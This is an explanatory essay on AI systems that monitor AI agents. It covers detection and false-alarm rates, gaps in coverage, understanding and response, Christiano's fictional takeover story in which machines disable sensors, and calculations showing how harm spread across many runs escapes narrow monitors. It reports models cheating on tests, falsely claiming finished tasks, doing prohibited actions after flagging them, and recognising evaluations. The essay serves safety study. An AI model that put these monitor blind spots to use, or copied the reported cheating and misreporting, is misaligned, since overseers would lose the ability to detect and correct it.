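# AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and what they miss without high-level understanding

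## What automated monitors see and what they lack

In automated monitoring of AI agents, one AI system, usually a language model, watches what another does and flags what looks wrong. Companies adopted it as they moved from chatbots, which answer a question and stop, to systems that work through long tasks with little human involvement. These systems now produce far more activity than people can read, so monitors read it and pass a small share to a person. But a monitor usually sees only one run of one agent, or a single action within that run, while the event that matters may be spread over many runs.

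### Agents, transcripts and monitors

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. When asked to fix a fault in a program, it opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Nobody sets these steps in advance, which makes agents useful but also hard to supervise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that an agent may, for example, delete files without notice, expose private data or make a payment that nobody approved. They argue that testing before release cannot cover all such cases because developers build agents to handle situations nobody has listed.

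A transcript records the instructions, reasoning, actions and results of one agent's run. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Transcripts are long, mostly dull and not fully reliable. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which the written reasoning did not reflect what drove an agent's actions, and to agents whose reports concealed failures.

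A monitor is an automated system, usually an AI model, that reads what another AI system does and flags what looks wrong. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect and can stop it, while others read the transcript afterwards. These two kinds of work fit the distinction between control and oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025). Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight often reviews what has already happened, and it can prevent the next failure only if some control is in place to act on its conclusions.

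Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real problems it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Escalation means passing a flagged case to a stronger monitor or a person.

### One action, from agent to person

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project's test data, and the agent prepares a command that deletes a database table. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a setting called auto mode has a monitor check the command before it runs. Anthropic describes the monitor as working in two stages. First, a fast filter gives only a yes or no on whether to block the action. Most actions pass this filter and run. If the filter flags an action, the monitor reasons through the case in writing before it decides.

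If the monitor blocks the deletion, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the developer for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system goes back to asking a person to approve actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That person is the developer who set the task and presumably knows whether anyone still needs the table.

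Inside a large company, the chain of review is longer, and the person at the end may never have heard of the project. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's own figures for August 2026. An online monitor checked every action of the company's internal agents before it ran. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. A separate system read the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a human, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

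So if the online monitor had let the deletion through, the transcript would still have had to be flagged, survive the automated review and rank among the week's fifty most urgent cases before anyone at the company read it. Those later steps are hard to judge from outside. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic tests its monitors on artificial transcripts containing harmful actions and publishes how often the monitors flag them, but does not publish how often those transcripts get past the later filters to a human reviewer. The monitors could therefore flag most harmful transcripts even if few of them ever reach a person.

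### Why monitors multiply

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Those agents made a billion decisions that month. If a person needed ten seconds to read and judge each one, reviewing them all would take more than 17,000 people working full time.

These figures don't include a comparable count of agents across the whole economy, but surveys give some idea of how widely agents are used. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 57% of the organisations surveyed used agents for work with several stages, and 16% used them for processes that cross several teams. These percentages come from a company that sells agents, and they don't measure how many agents each firm runs. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026)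 reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use, so more of what a monitor reads now has an effect in the world.

One alternative is to have people approve each step, which companies have tried. But users who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this as approval fatigue. They also argue that AI systems make errors in patterns that checks of only the finished product miss. Even this lighter review takes more time than people have. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

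One objection to monitoring is that companies should instead restrict what agents can do, for instance by confining them to a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from other systems. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that restrictions matter but reply that restrictions only work against failures someone has predicted. That seems right, if incomplete. A sandbox can block an agent's access to the payroll but cannot detect misuse by an agent that has legitimate access.

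Automated monitors cost money too, and this affects their design. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of filters, which check model outputs for policy breaches, from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on everything and kept more intensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. Auto mode's two stages save computing in the same way. As a result, most of what agents do gets only a quick check from a monitor that is given very little information.

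### The five parts of high-level understanding

High-level understanding is knowing what a set of events means as a whole. It has five parts, and a monitor can have some of them without the others.

The most basic thing a monitor can lack is knowledge of what the agent had permission to do. A request for a password looks much the same in a transcript whether or not the agent is entitled to it, just as a man carrying a television out of a house looks much the same whether or not the owner hired him to move it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in one of them, a model sought credentials without authorisation.

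Monitors can also lack what happened earlier in a long run. A pharmacist sees nothing odd in a prescription for sleeping pills until she learns that it is the customer's third that week. The median stretch of unattended work by Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An action late in such a long run may depend on a permission or a mistake from hundreds of steps earlier.

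A monitor also needs to know what other agents were doing. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several agents, and explains that requests can look harmless individually even when the whole is harmful. Problems can also be missed when nobody intends harm. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures that arise when one agent does not give another the information it needs, or does not ask for information it needs itself. A monitor reading only the second agent's transcript would see sensible work and miss that the agent lacked a necessary fact.

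A fourth part is knowing what the work means in its field. Most people would see nothing unusual in a bookkeeping entry dated 31 December, but an auditor may recognise it as next year's income booked early. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents take on new clients, verifying identities and pulling credit histories. When a monitor flags a possible breach of the rules, somebody has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking and not just skill at sorting alarms.

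Finally, a monitor needs to know whom to alert. Even if it recognizes a danger, its report is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act in time. With AI agents, the right person may be the user, a security team, the owner of a database or someone at another company.

Researchers studying human supervisors have arrived at much the same list. Mitchell and colleagues say that a person who approves an agent's actions must judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's goals, plan, present state and past actions. Manheim and Homewood say an overseer should know a system's inputs, outputs and components, how the components interact and how the whole system responds to change. Both papers are about people, but if a company has a monitor do the first reading of the transcripts, the monitor needs the same knowledge.

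### Capable models without the facts

A monitor often lacks understanding because it receives too little information, and a stronger model would receive no more. The monitor in auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a capable model, when Anthropic described the design. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent sends to its tools. In the case of the deleted table, it would have the request to tidy up test data and the command to delete. If the agent had opened the table a minute earlier and found live customer orders in it, that discovery would be in the transcript but not in the part the monitor reads.

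Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the monitor may let a risky action through if the user's intention is ambiguous, or if there is too little context about the environment to reveal the risk. Monitoring with a narrow view takes little compute, and the agent's own account cannot sway a monitor that never reads it, but some harmful actions look ordinary without the missing context.

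Facts can also be missing because of privacy, divided ownership of records, or gaps in what gets logged. In the monitoring service that Abdullahi describes, business customers keep their own transcripts, and Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but cannot open the prompts and answers. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that several parties hold the records of a bank's agents and do not share them. Other facts never enter a log, such as a manager's spoken approval of a change during lunch.

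Giving the monitor more information would help in some of these cases, but it would not fully solve the problem. The full record of an agent's work is long, dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. A model given every fact may still fail to put them together.

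### Three gaps

A problem can escape human attention in three ways. In a coverage gap, no monitor is watching the activity. In an understanding gap, a monitor watches the activity or a system records it, but no person or system recognises what it means. In a response gap, a person or system recognises the problem, but it does not reach anyone able to act in time.

If one of the bank's agents sends client files to an outside address, any of three gaps in monitoring could leave the clients unprotected. The bank has a coverage gap if the agent runs on a supplier's servers and the bank receives no logs. It has an understanding gap if it has the log, but the monitor passed the upload as routine because it had no information showing that the address was outside the bank. It has a response gap if the monitor flagged the transfer correctly, but the case ranked fifty-first in a week when the staff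 read only fifty.

The remedies differ, however. More monitors or better logs can close a coverage gap, but they may do little for an understanding gap. Manheim and Homewood, discussing human reviewers, explain that further review helps when a reviewer misses a mistake through ordinary fallibility, but not when the reviewer lacks the understanding needed to find that type of failure. The same should hold for adding a second monitor that sees no more than the first. A response gap needs a different remedy, such as a shorter route to the right person or fewer alarms competing for that person's time.

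Gaps in coverage are sometimes hard to separate from gaps in understanding. In auto mode, the transcript records the result of opening the table, but the monitor never receives it. This counts as an understanding gap because the fact is in the transcript and nobody has connected it with the deletion, even though the fix is to show the monitor more.

Reports of real failures seldom give enough detail to show how monitoring failed. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The delay could mean that no monitor was watching, that a monitor mistook the exposure for normal traffic, or that an alarm went off at once and sat unread in a queue.

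## The argument that many monitors can leave people uninformed

A company could have monitors read everything its agents do, and its staff could still know little about what is going on. One detailed version of this worry is *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a piece of fiction published in 2021 by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). In an outer failure, the objective itself is wrong because people reward the wrong thing, and the system learns exactly what they reward.

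### A world that only machines can audit

Christiano begins by describing an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, and invest money based on forecasts and audits that other AI systems produce. People can follow all this at first, but the factory designes eventually become so complicated that nobody can say why one is better than another, and people start to judge the work by its results. Shareholders get their payouts, the products sell, and cities survive simulated wars unharmed.

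Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted messages from the city make everything look fine.

People fix each of these problems. They penalise advisers when fraud later comes to light, score factories on the corrected accounts, and watch the city by satellite as well as listening to its messages. The systems learn from these corrections that their results must look good next year as well as today. People then audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices, and back up each camera with a hundred others. This works for a long time. People can see that harm is rare, but they can't explain how the regulations and surveillance keep it rare.

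Eventually the monitoring becomes too sophisticated for people to understand or improve. AI watchdogs could once explain a danger in terms people understood, and their warnings led to real changes. Now people cannot tell a true warning from a false one. When they order an investigation, one AI auditor finds nothing, while another, trained to be more sceptical, always reports a problem but cannot demonstrate it. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machinery whose purpose they cannot work out.

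The final failure happens in the sensors, most of which machines have built and installed. The whole system now works to prevent any report of trouble. If a catastrophe were going to show up on camera, forecasts would include it and people would prevent it. The catastrophe they fail to prevent is one in which the detection machinery itself fails. Machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and fill the records with good news, so every report stays favourable while people lose control or die.

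Christiano did not offer this story as a prediction. He wrote that alignment is somewhat harder in it than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Those figures are not the story's probability, and multiplying them would not give it, because how badly things end depends partly on how hard alignment is. In a family of stories he thought likely, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft much earlier, so people would at least know that something was wrong.

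### Testing the premises

People already judge some automated work by its results because they lack time to examine it. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to check against. Results can mislead, too. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), an agent that seems to have succeeded may have lost track of key decisions or cut corners to finish. But an engineer with a free afternoon can usually still examine one agent's work in detail and understand it, which the inspectors in Christiano's factory story cannot do.

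There is also some evidence that AI systems will produce results that only look good. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether models cheat, meaning that they reach a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often their chain of thought did not mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. The researchers did detect the cheating in these tests, but the institute warned that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect. Christiano's story depends on correction teaching a model to avoid discovery rather than to stop cheating, and whether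 it does is still an open question.

For now, people can still understand monitoring. Monitors read text and write their findings in text, so a person can open a flagged transcript and check it. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites recent evidence that people are becoming less able to evaluate the reasoning of the most advanced models from their chain of thought. The written reasoning may stop reflecting the real reasoning or become unreadable, or models may need it less. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes in one. Even if the chain of thought stopped being useful to monitors, the commands an agent sends would remain readable, so a monitor would lose the agent's stated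 reasons before it lost the record of its actions.

The story depends most heavily on people being unable to recognise a true warning. When Christiano published it, a reader asked why some security AI would not earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain such risks if they could understand the explanations. His story therefore needs plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. Such a plan might rely on interactions between computer systems that nobody can work out and that would be too expensive to test. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view. The assumption is strong because if people could verify even one warning in ten, they could learn which monitors to trust on the rest.

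The argument also relies on the strong assumption that a failure leaves no trace, which Christiano himself had given a reason to doubt. In a comment on his earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages, with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. It would break down sooner if the models reading the sensors made the same errors and so missed the same hints.

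Finally, people in the story cannot turn back. A country that stopped on its own would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano added on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then oppose undoing the changes, and that most of this "everyone" would be AI systems. Being unable to turn back affects how much harm follows, but people could be just as uninformed if they were still free to shut everything down.

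### Seeing too little and understanding too little

People can easily confuse two worries about monitoring. Monitors may have too little information to recognise a problem, or they may have enough but produce findings that people cannot follow.

With a list of the bank's own addresses, the bank's monitor would have recognised the transfer of client files. Suppose instead that a monitor has all the bank's records and reports that the transfer is one step in a scheme involving forty suppliers and a type of contract that no employee understands. The warning is timely and correct, but the manager who reads it can't tell whether to stop the transfer.

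Christiano's story mainly supports the worry that people cannot follow what is happening. Giving every monitor in the story every record would hardly change the plot, because the sensors already cover nearly everything. The story is therefore poor evidence that a monitor limited to one transcript will miss an event spread over many, and that claim needs separate support.

The two problems also call for different remedies. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists related hazards separately. For harm that builds up over many turns, its suggested remedies include evaluating whole runs and keeping a lasting record of risk. For "fictional human oversight", in which review exists formally but reviewers lack the time, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently, the remedies include a budget for review and access to primary evidence. Unlike the people in Christiano's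 story, many of these reviewers could understand the case if they had the means.

Giving a monitor a wider view can make its findings harder for people to check. Suppose a bank adds an AI system that reads forty transcripts together and reports what they show as a whole. It may catch something that forty separate monitors, each reading one transcript, missed. But a person might need days to check a conclusion drawn from all forty, compared with a minute for a single flagged command.

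### Getting what people can measure

In a 2019 essay, Christiano explained why people might end up relying on reports that no longer match reality. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to use this method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick score shows whether her election would bring about the society he wants. Christiano argued that machine learning widens this gap by making it possible to try a huge number of strategies for any goal that can be scored. Police may find it easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and advisers may find it easier to increase a client's wealth on paper than the client's actual control over resources.

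In Christiano's account, people notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. Eventually, choosing the measures becomes too hard for human reasoning, so that too is done by trial and error, guided by some further measure. People may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

The same problem can arise in a monitoring team. Managers can track alarms, response times and reported incidents, but not incidents that nobody recognised. If they reward a low number of reports, they reward making problems harder to report as much as preventing them.

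The strength of this pressure is disputed. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* contains the objection that politicians feel little pressure to pursue easily measured goals. Economic growth is easy to measure, yet politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising it. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* sets out three objections without claiming that any is decisive. According to its summary, the argument depends heavily on the gap between easy and hard goals being much larger for machine-learning models than for people and their institutions. If the gap is about the same, AI would speed up a familiar problem without changing its nature.

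In *On Monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot accurately monitor advanced AI systems to predict certain capabilities before they appear, because the systems are unpredictable and human comprehension is limited. Even if he is right, it does not follow that advanced AI cannot be monitored. A monitor may be able to recognise what an agent has just done even if nobody can predict what a model will become able to do. It may also catch most of what matters without catching everything.

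### Small errors and confident conclusions

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026), describes a nearer-term way for people to end up misinformed. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of safety research and each generation of agents helps to establish that the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and are concerned instead with honest mistakes.

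Such errors arise in what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a more advanced model is much harder to supervise. Work that looks routine also involves such decisions. For example, both a monitor and an agent that tests another model for misbehaviour have to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript.

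Human review may leave the worst mistakes in place. Training rewards agents for work that people approve, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those that people overlook. Some are also unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Reviewers also catch less when the volume of work forces them to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for current models, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

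An assessment can also be wrong when every piece of research behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new model is not scheming. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose a safety team starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the ten results are independent, they multiply the odds in favour of safety by two ten times over:

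2¹⁰ = 1,024

The odds against scheming are then 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten results rest on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, they double the odds only once, and the chance of scheming is one in three. A manager who receives ten all-clears from ten monitors faces the same problem, particularly if the monitors are copies of one model.

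In most fields, later work exposes errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. That mistake did little harm while it lasted, but people who misjudge a dangerous AI model might discover the error only after deploying it. Errors in everyday monitoring are usually easier to correct, because a company that finds a missed data leak can trace it and adjust its monitors. The argument therefore applies most strongly to decisions that a company can't easily reverse, such as giving a new model wide access to its systems.

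Bowkis and colleagues argue that many monitors can leave people uninformed, but they do not measure how often this happens. They propose ways to test it. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a body of research, and another team tries to find them with AI help.

### Plain evidence and easy checks

One reply to all these arguments is that serious misconduct is often obvious from a single record. For example, a person can see the problem with a command that copies a customer database to an unknown server without having a theory of the economy. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, and his co-authors regard monitoring actions alone as a baseline for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Taylor personally thinks people can usually catch today's AI systems when they deliberately do bad things, for instance because the chain of thought reveals it or because the systems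 admit it. However, UK AISI found that models did not reliably report their own cheating, which is a reason not to rely on admissions.

Christiano's story is compatible with this reply, because the people in it prevent every disaster they can see. But the reply does not cover harm made up of steps that each look ordinary, or harm that only a specialist would recognise.

Checking work can also be much easier than doing it. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that a colleague can follow in an afternoon. An AI system that traces stolen money through a chain of companies could give an investigator the five bank records that prove where it went. Some researchers hope to extend this advantage through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges only the step that decides the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for safety assessments,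 because some steps would still require difficult judgement and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

The advantage is also greater for warnings than for all-clears. A warning can come with evidence, such as a payment that a person can confirm with the bank. An all-clear covering a million transcripts has no such evidence, and confirming it would mean going through the transcripts again. So easy checking is a good answer to Christiano's claim that people will lose the ability to recognise true warnings, but it does less to show that nothing is wrong when the monitors give no warning.

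### What 25 experts expect

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for UK AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems might decline. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organisations and universities. According to UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on features that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests.

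The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Some are already visible, such as advanced models increasingly recognising when they are being tested and changing their behaviour. Others would arise only with new designs. Future systems might store memories in a form people cannot read, or they might keep learning between sessions, in which case an audit would describe a model that has since changed.

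Some of this loss could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on. Here the report comes closest to Christiano's story, in which people lose sight of what is happening without any single event that makes this clear to them. Unlike the people in his story, developers can still act. Taylor and his co-authors recommend that developers measure these features and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. They also advise leaving the most informative signals out of training, so that the signals remain an independent check. They think existing techniques could probably have prevented some past failures of oversight.

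The report uses "likely" to mean a 55–75% chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These probabilities are judgements that nobody has yet been able to check against a record of similar forecasts. Several of the more than twenty possible problems it lists could have the same cause, so listing that many does not make decline twenty times as likely. The 25 interviews are useful for finding mechanisms that one researcher would have missed, but they cannot show how often monitors fail.

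Fiction has a similar limit. Christiano's story shows which assumption the outcome depends on, but doesn't estimate how often that assumption holds. Christiano himself wrote in a 2019 essay that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." In the comments on that essay, Wei Dai worried that a vivid account of one danger would lead readers to think it was the main or only one.

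The experts disagreed about several questions that directly affect monitoring, including whether developers will adopt designs in which all reasoning happens in a model's internal state. Such designs would remove one of the strongest sources of evidence that monitors now have. The experts also disagreed about whether training a model to be honest about its reasoning will still work once the model is in real use.

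They also disagreed about honeypots, staged situations meant to bring out a model's bad behaviour before release. Researchers have publicly argued about such tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research felt that criticism from UK AISI grouped his work with weaker studies, although the institute had credited one of his papers with a strong control condition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recounts a comparison with the ape-language studies of the 1970s that warns against reading human-like strategy into a model's behaviour.

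The most practically important disagreement is about whether companies could prevent enough harm by monitoring only agents' actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. They could manage without monitoring the chain of thought if most serious harm is visible in a single action, but if the harm is usually spread over many ordinary-looking actions, they would need monitors that can connect those actions.

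## Calculating what many narrow monitors miss

How much a set of monitors misses depends on how rare serious problems are, how often several monitors make the same mistake, whether a single transcript contains the evidence, and how long a person needs to understand a case. Simple mathematical models with illustrative numbers show how much each factor matters.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs a day, and 100 of those runs contain something a person ought to know about. A monitor that reads every run, with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would flag 95 of those 100 runs and about 10,000 of the others. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking one day's alarms would take about 1,680 hours, or 210 eight-hour working days.

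Fewer than one in a hundred of those alarms is real. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of runs that matter, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the example, p is 0.00001, and the formula shows that 0.94% of alarms are real. The false-alarm rate affects this result most because it applies to almost every run. A perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 0.99%, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise it to 49% and cut the reviewing to about four working days.

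People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge what an alarm means, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this to software that looks for computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even software that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

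The illustration's volumes are realistic for a large AI company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) infers from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitors read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and flag one or two in every thousand. The illustration's false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too low. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested three recent models, which had false-alarm rates of 12% to 88% when they judged whether a case warranted telling the user. However, that judgement was harder than spotting an obvious breach, and the test had only 50 harmless samples per benchmark, too few to measure a rate as low as 0.1%.

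An all-clear from the monitor is far more reliable than an alarm. Of the nearly 10 million runs it does not flag, only five contain problems. But a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of runs correctly, compared with 99.9% for the monitor that catches 95 of the 100 problems. A company that chose between them by overall accuracy would therefore choose the one that catches no problems.

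The calculation departs most from practice in assuming that a person reads every alarm. Anthropic, for example, puts further automated review between the first flag and the human reviewer. If a second monitor checked the 10,095 alarms and had the same two error rates, it would pass on about 90 real problems and 10 false alarms. Two people could read them all in a day, and the base-rate problem would be largely solved.

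However, the harmless runs that reach the second monitor already looked suspicious to the first. If the second monitor flagged 10% of them instead of 0.1%, people would receive 1,000 false alarms along with the 90 real ones. A second stage therefore helps most if it sees more than the first.

Another remedy is to wait before acting on a signal, so that more evidence can accumulate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detection system useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting times. But waiting works better against an intruder who returns over several days than against an agent that can delete a database with one command.

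### Monitors that fail together

Companies can also have several monitors read the same run. As an illustration, suppose there are five, and each misses 20% of real problems. If their errors are independent, so that one monitor's mistake makes the others no more likely to err, the chance that all five miss a problem is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or 0.032%. About one problem in 3,000 would get past them all.

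Five copies of one model reading the same commands are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. Two cooling pumps, for example, give a plant little protection against a power cut if both run off the same supply. Monitors might fail together because they have the same training data or instructions, or because they all lack the same fact. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch.

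The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for this. It divides each component's failures into those that are its own and those that strike the whole group at once. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the shared fraction. If each of n monitors has a miss rate of q, the chance that all of them miss is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If a tenth of the misses share one cause, β is 0.1 and the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.18⁵, or about 2%. That is about 63 times what it would be if the misses were independent. Nearly all of the joint rate comes from the shared term, 0.02. The version of the model in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in an engineering software manual, leaves out multiple independent failures.

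The illustrative figures below show what happens as the company adds monitors. The last column assumes that any one monitor can raise an alarm, and that each monitor independently raises false alarms on 0.1% of 10 million runs.

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are shared | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 20,000 |
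| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 30,000 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 2.0% | 49,900 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 99,600 |

Monitors added after the third improve detection little, but each one adds false alarms. Five monitors raise nearly five times as many false alarms as one. Adding more monitors cannot bring the joint miss rate below 2%, because all the monitors share that part of their failures. Halving the shared fraction to 5% would lower the joint miss rate to about 1% with the same five monitors. The company could try to do this by giving one monitor different records to read or by building it on a different model.

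Requiring two of the five monitors to agree would reduce false alarms and raise the miss rate from 2.0% to about 2.4%. If false alarms were independent, only about 100 harmless runs a day would get two flags. But false alarms can share causes, and if a tenth of them did, nearly 1,100 harmless runs a day would get at least two flags.

There is some evidence that flags cluster even when they all come from one detector. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a test of a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% for each call an agent made. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of runs would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59% because the flags tended to fall in the same runs. Clustering reduces the number of runs with a false alarm, but it also makes a second flag on the same run weaker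 evidence than it would be if flags were independent.

The beta-factor model is crude because it cannot represent a cause that makes three monitors fail and leaves two working. Engineers use models with more parameters for such cases. The larger problem is choosing β, which for AI monitors requires measuring how strongly their errors correlate. Each monitor's miss rate alone is not enough to determine this. For example, if five monitors all miss the same 20% of problems, the five together also miss 20%.

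### Events that no single record contains

In both calculations, each problem lies within a single run. Some events exist only in the relation between runs, and a simple example shows how completely a narrow monitor can miss them.

Give each of two agents a random bit, a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and say that the event has occurred if the bits match. A monitor reads the first agent's record and finds a 1. The event has occurred if the second agent also holds a 1, and the chance of that is one half. It would have been one half if the monitor had found a 0, or if it had read nothing at all. With X and Y for the two bits,

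P(X = 1 | X = Y) = P(X = 1 | X ≠ Y) = ½

The monitor sees a fair coin whether or not the event occurs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate under any rule. For instance, a monitor that flags every 1 flags half of the matches and half of the non-matches. A more capable model could do no better with the same record. A simple comparison of both records, however, would detect every match with no false alarms.

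Comparing the monitors' verdicts helps only if the verdicts preserve the relevant information. If each monitor flagged every 1, someone who compared the flags could work out whether the bits matched. But neither bit is suspicious by itself, so a sensible monitor would pass both runs, and someone comparing the two all-clears couldn't tell whether the bits matched.

A monitor with a wider but incomplete view can also fail. Suppose ten agents each hold a random bit, and the event is that the number of 1s is even. A monitor that reads nine of the ten bits still can't do better than chance at telling whether the event occurred, because the last bit is equally likely to make the number of 1s even or odd.

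Real events are seldom hidden this well. For a harmless example, suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second, and the company allows each agent to send it up to ten a second. One morning 150 agents happen to need the same file, and together they send 1,500 requests a second. The server becomes very slow and delays everyone's work. Each transcript shows an agent doing its job within its limit, so a monitor that checks transcripts one at a time finds no breach.

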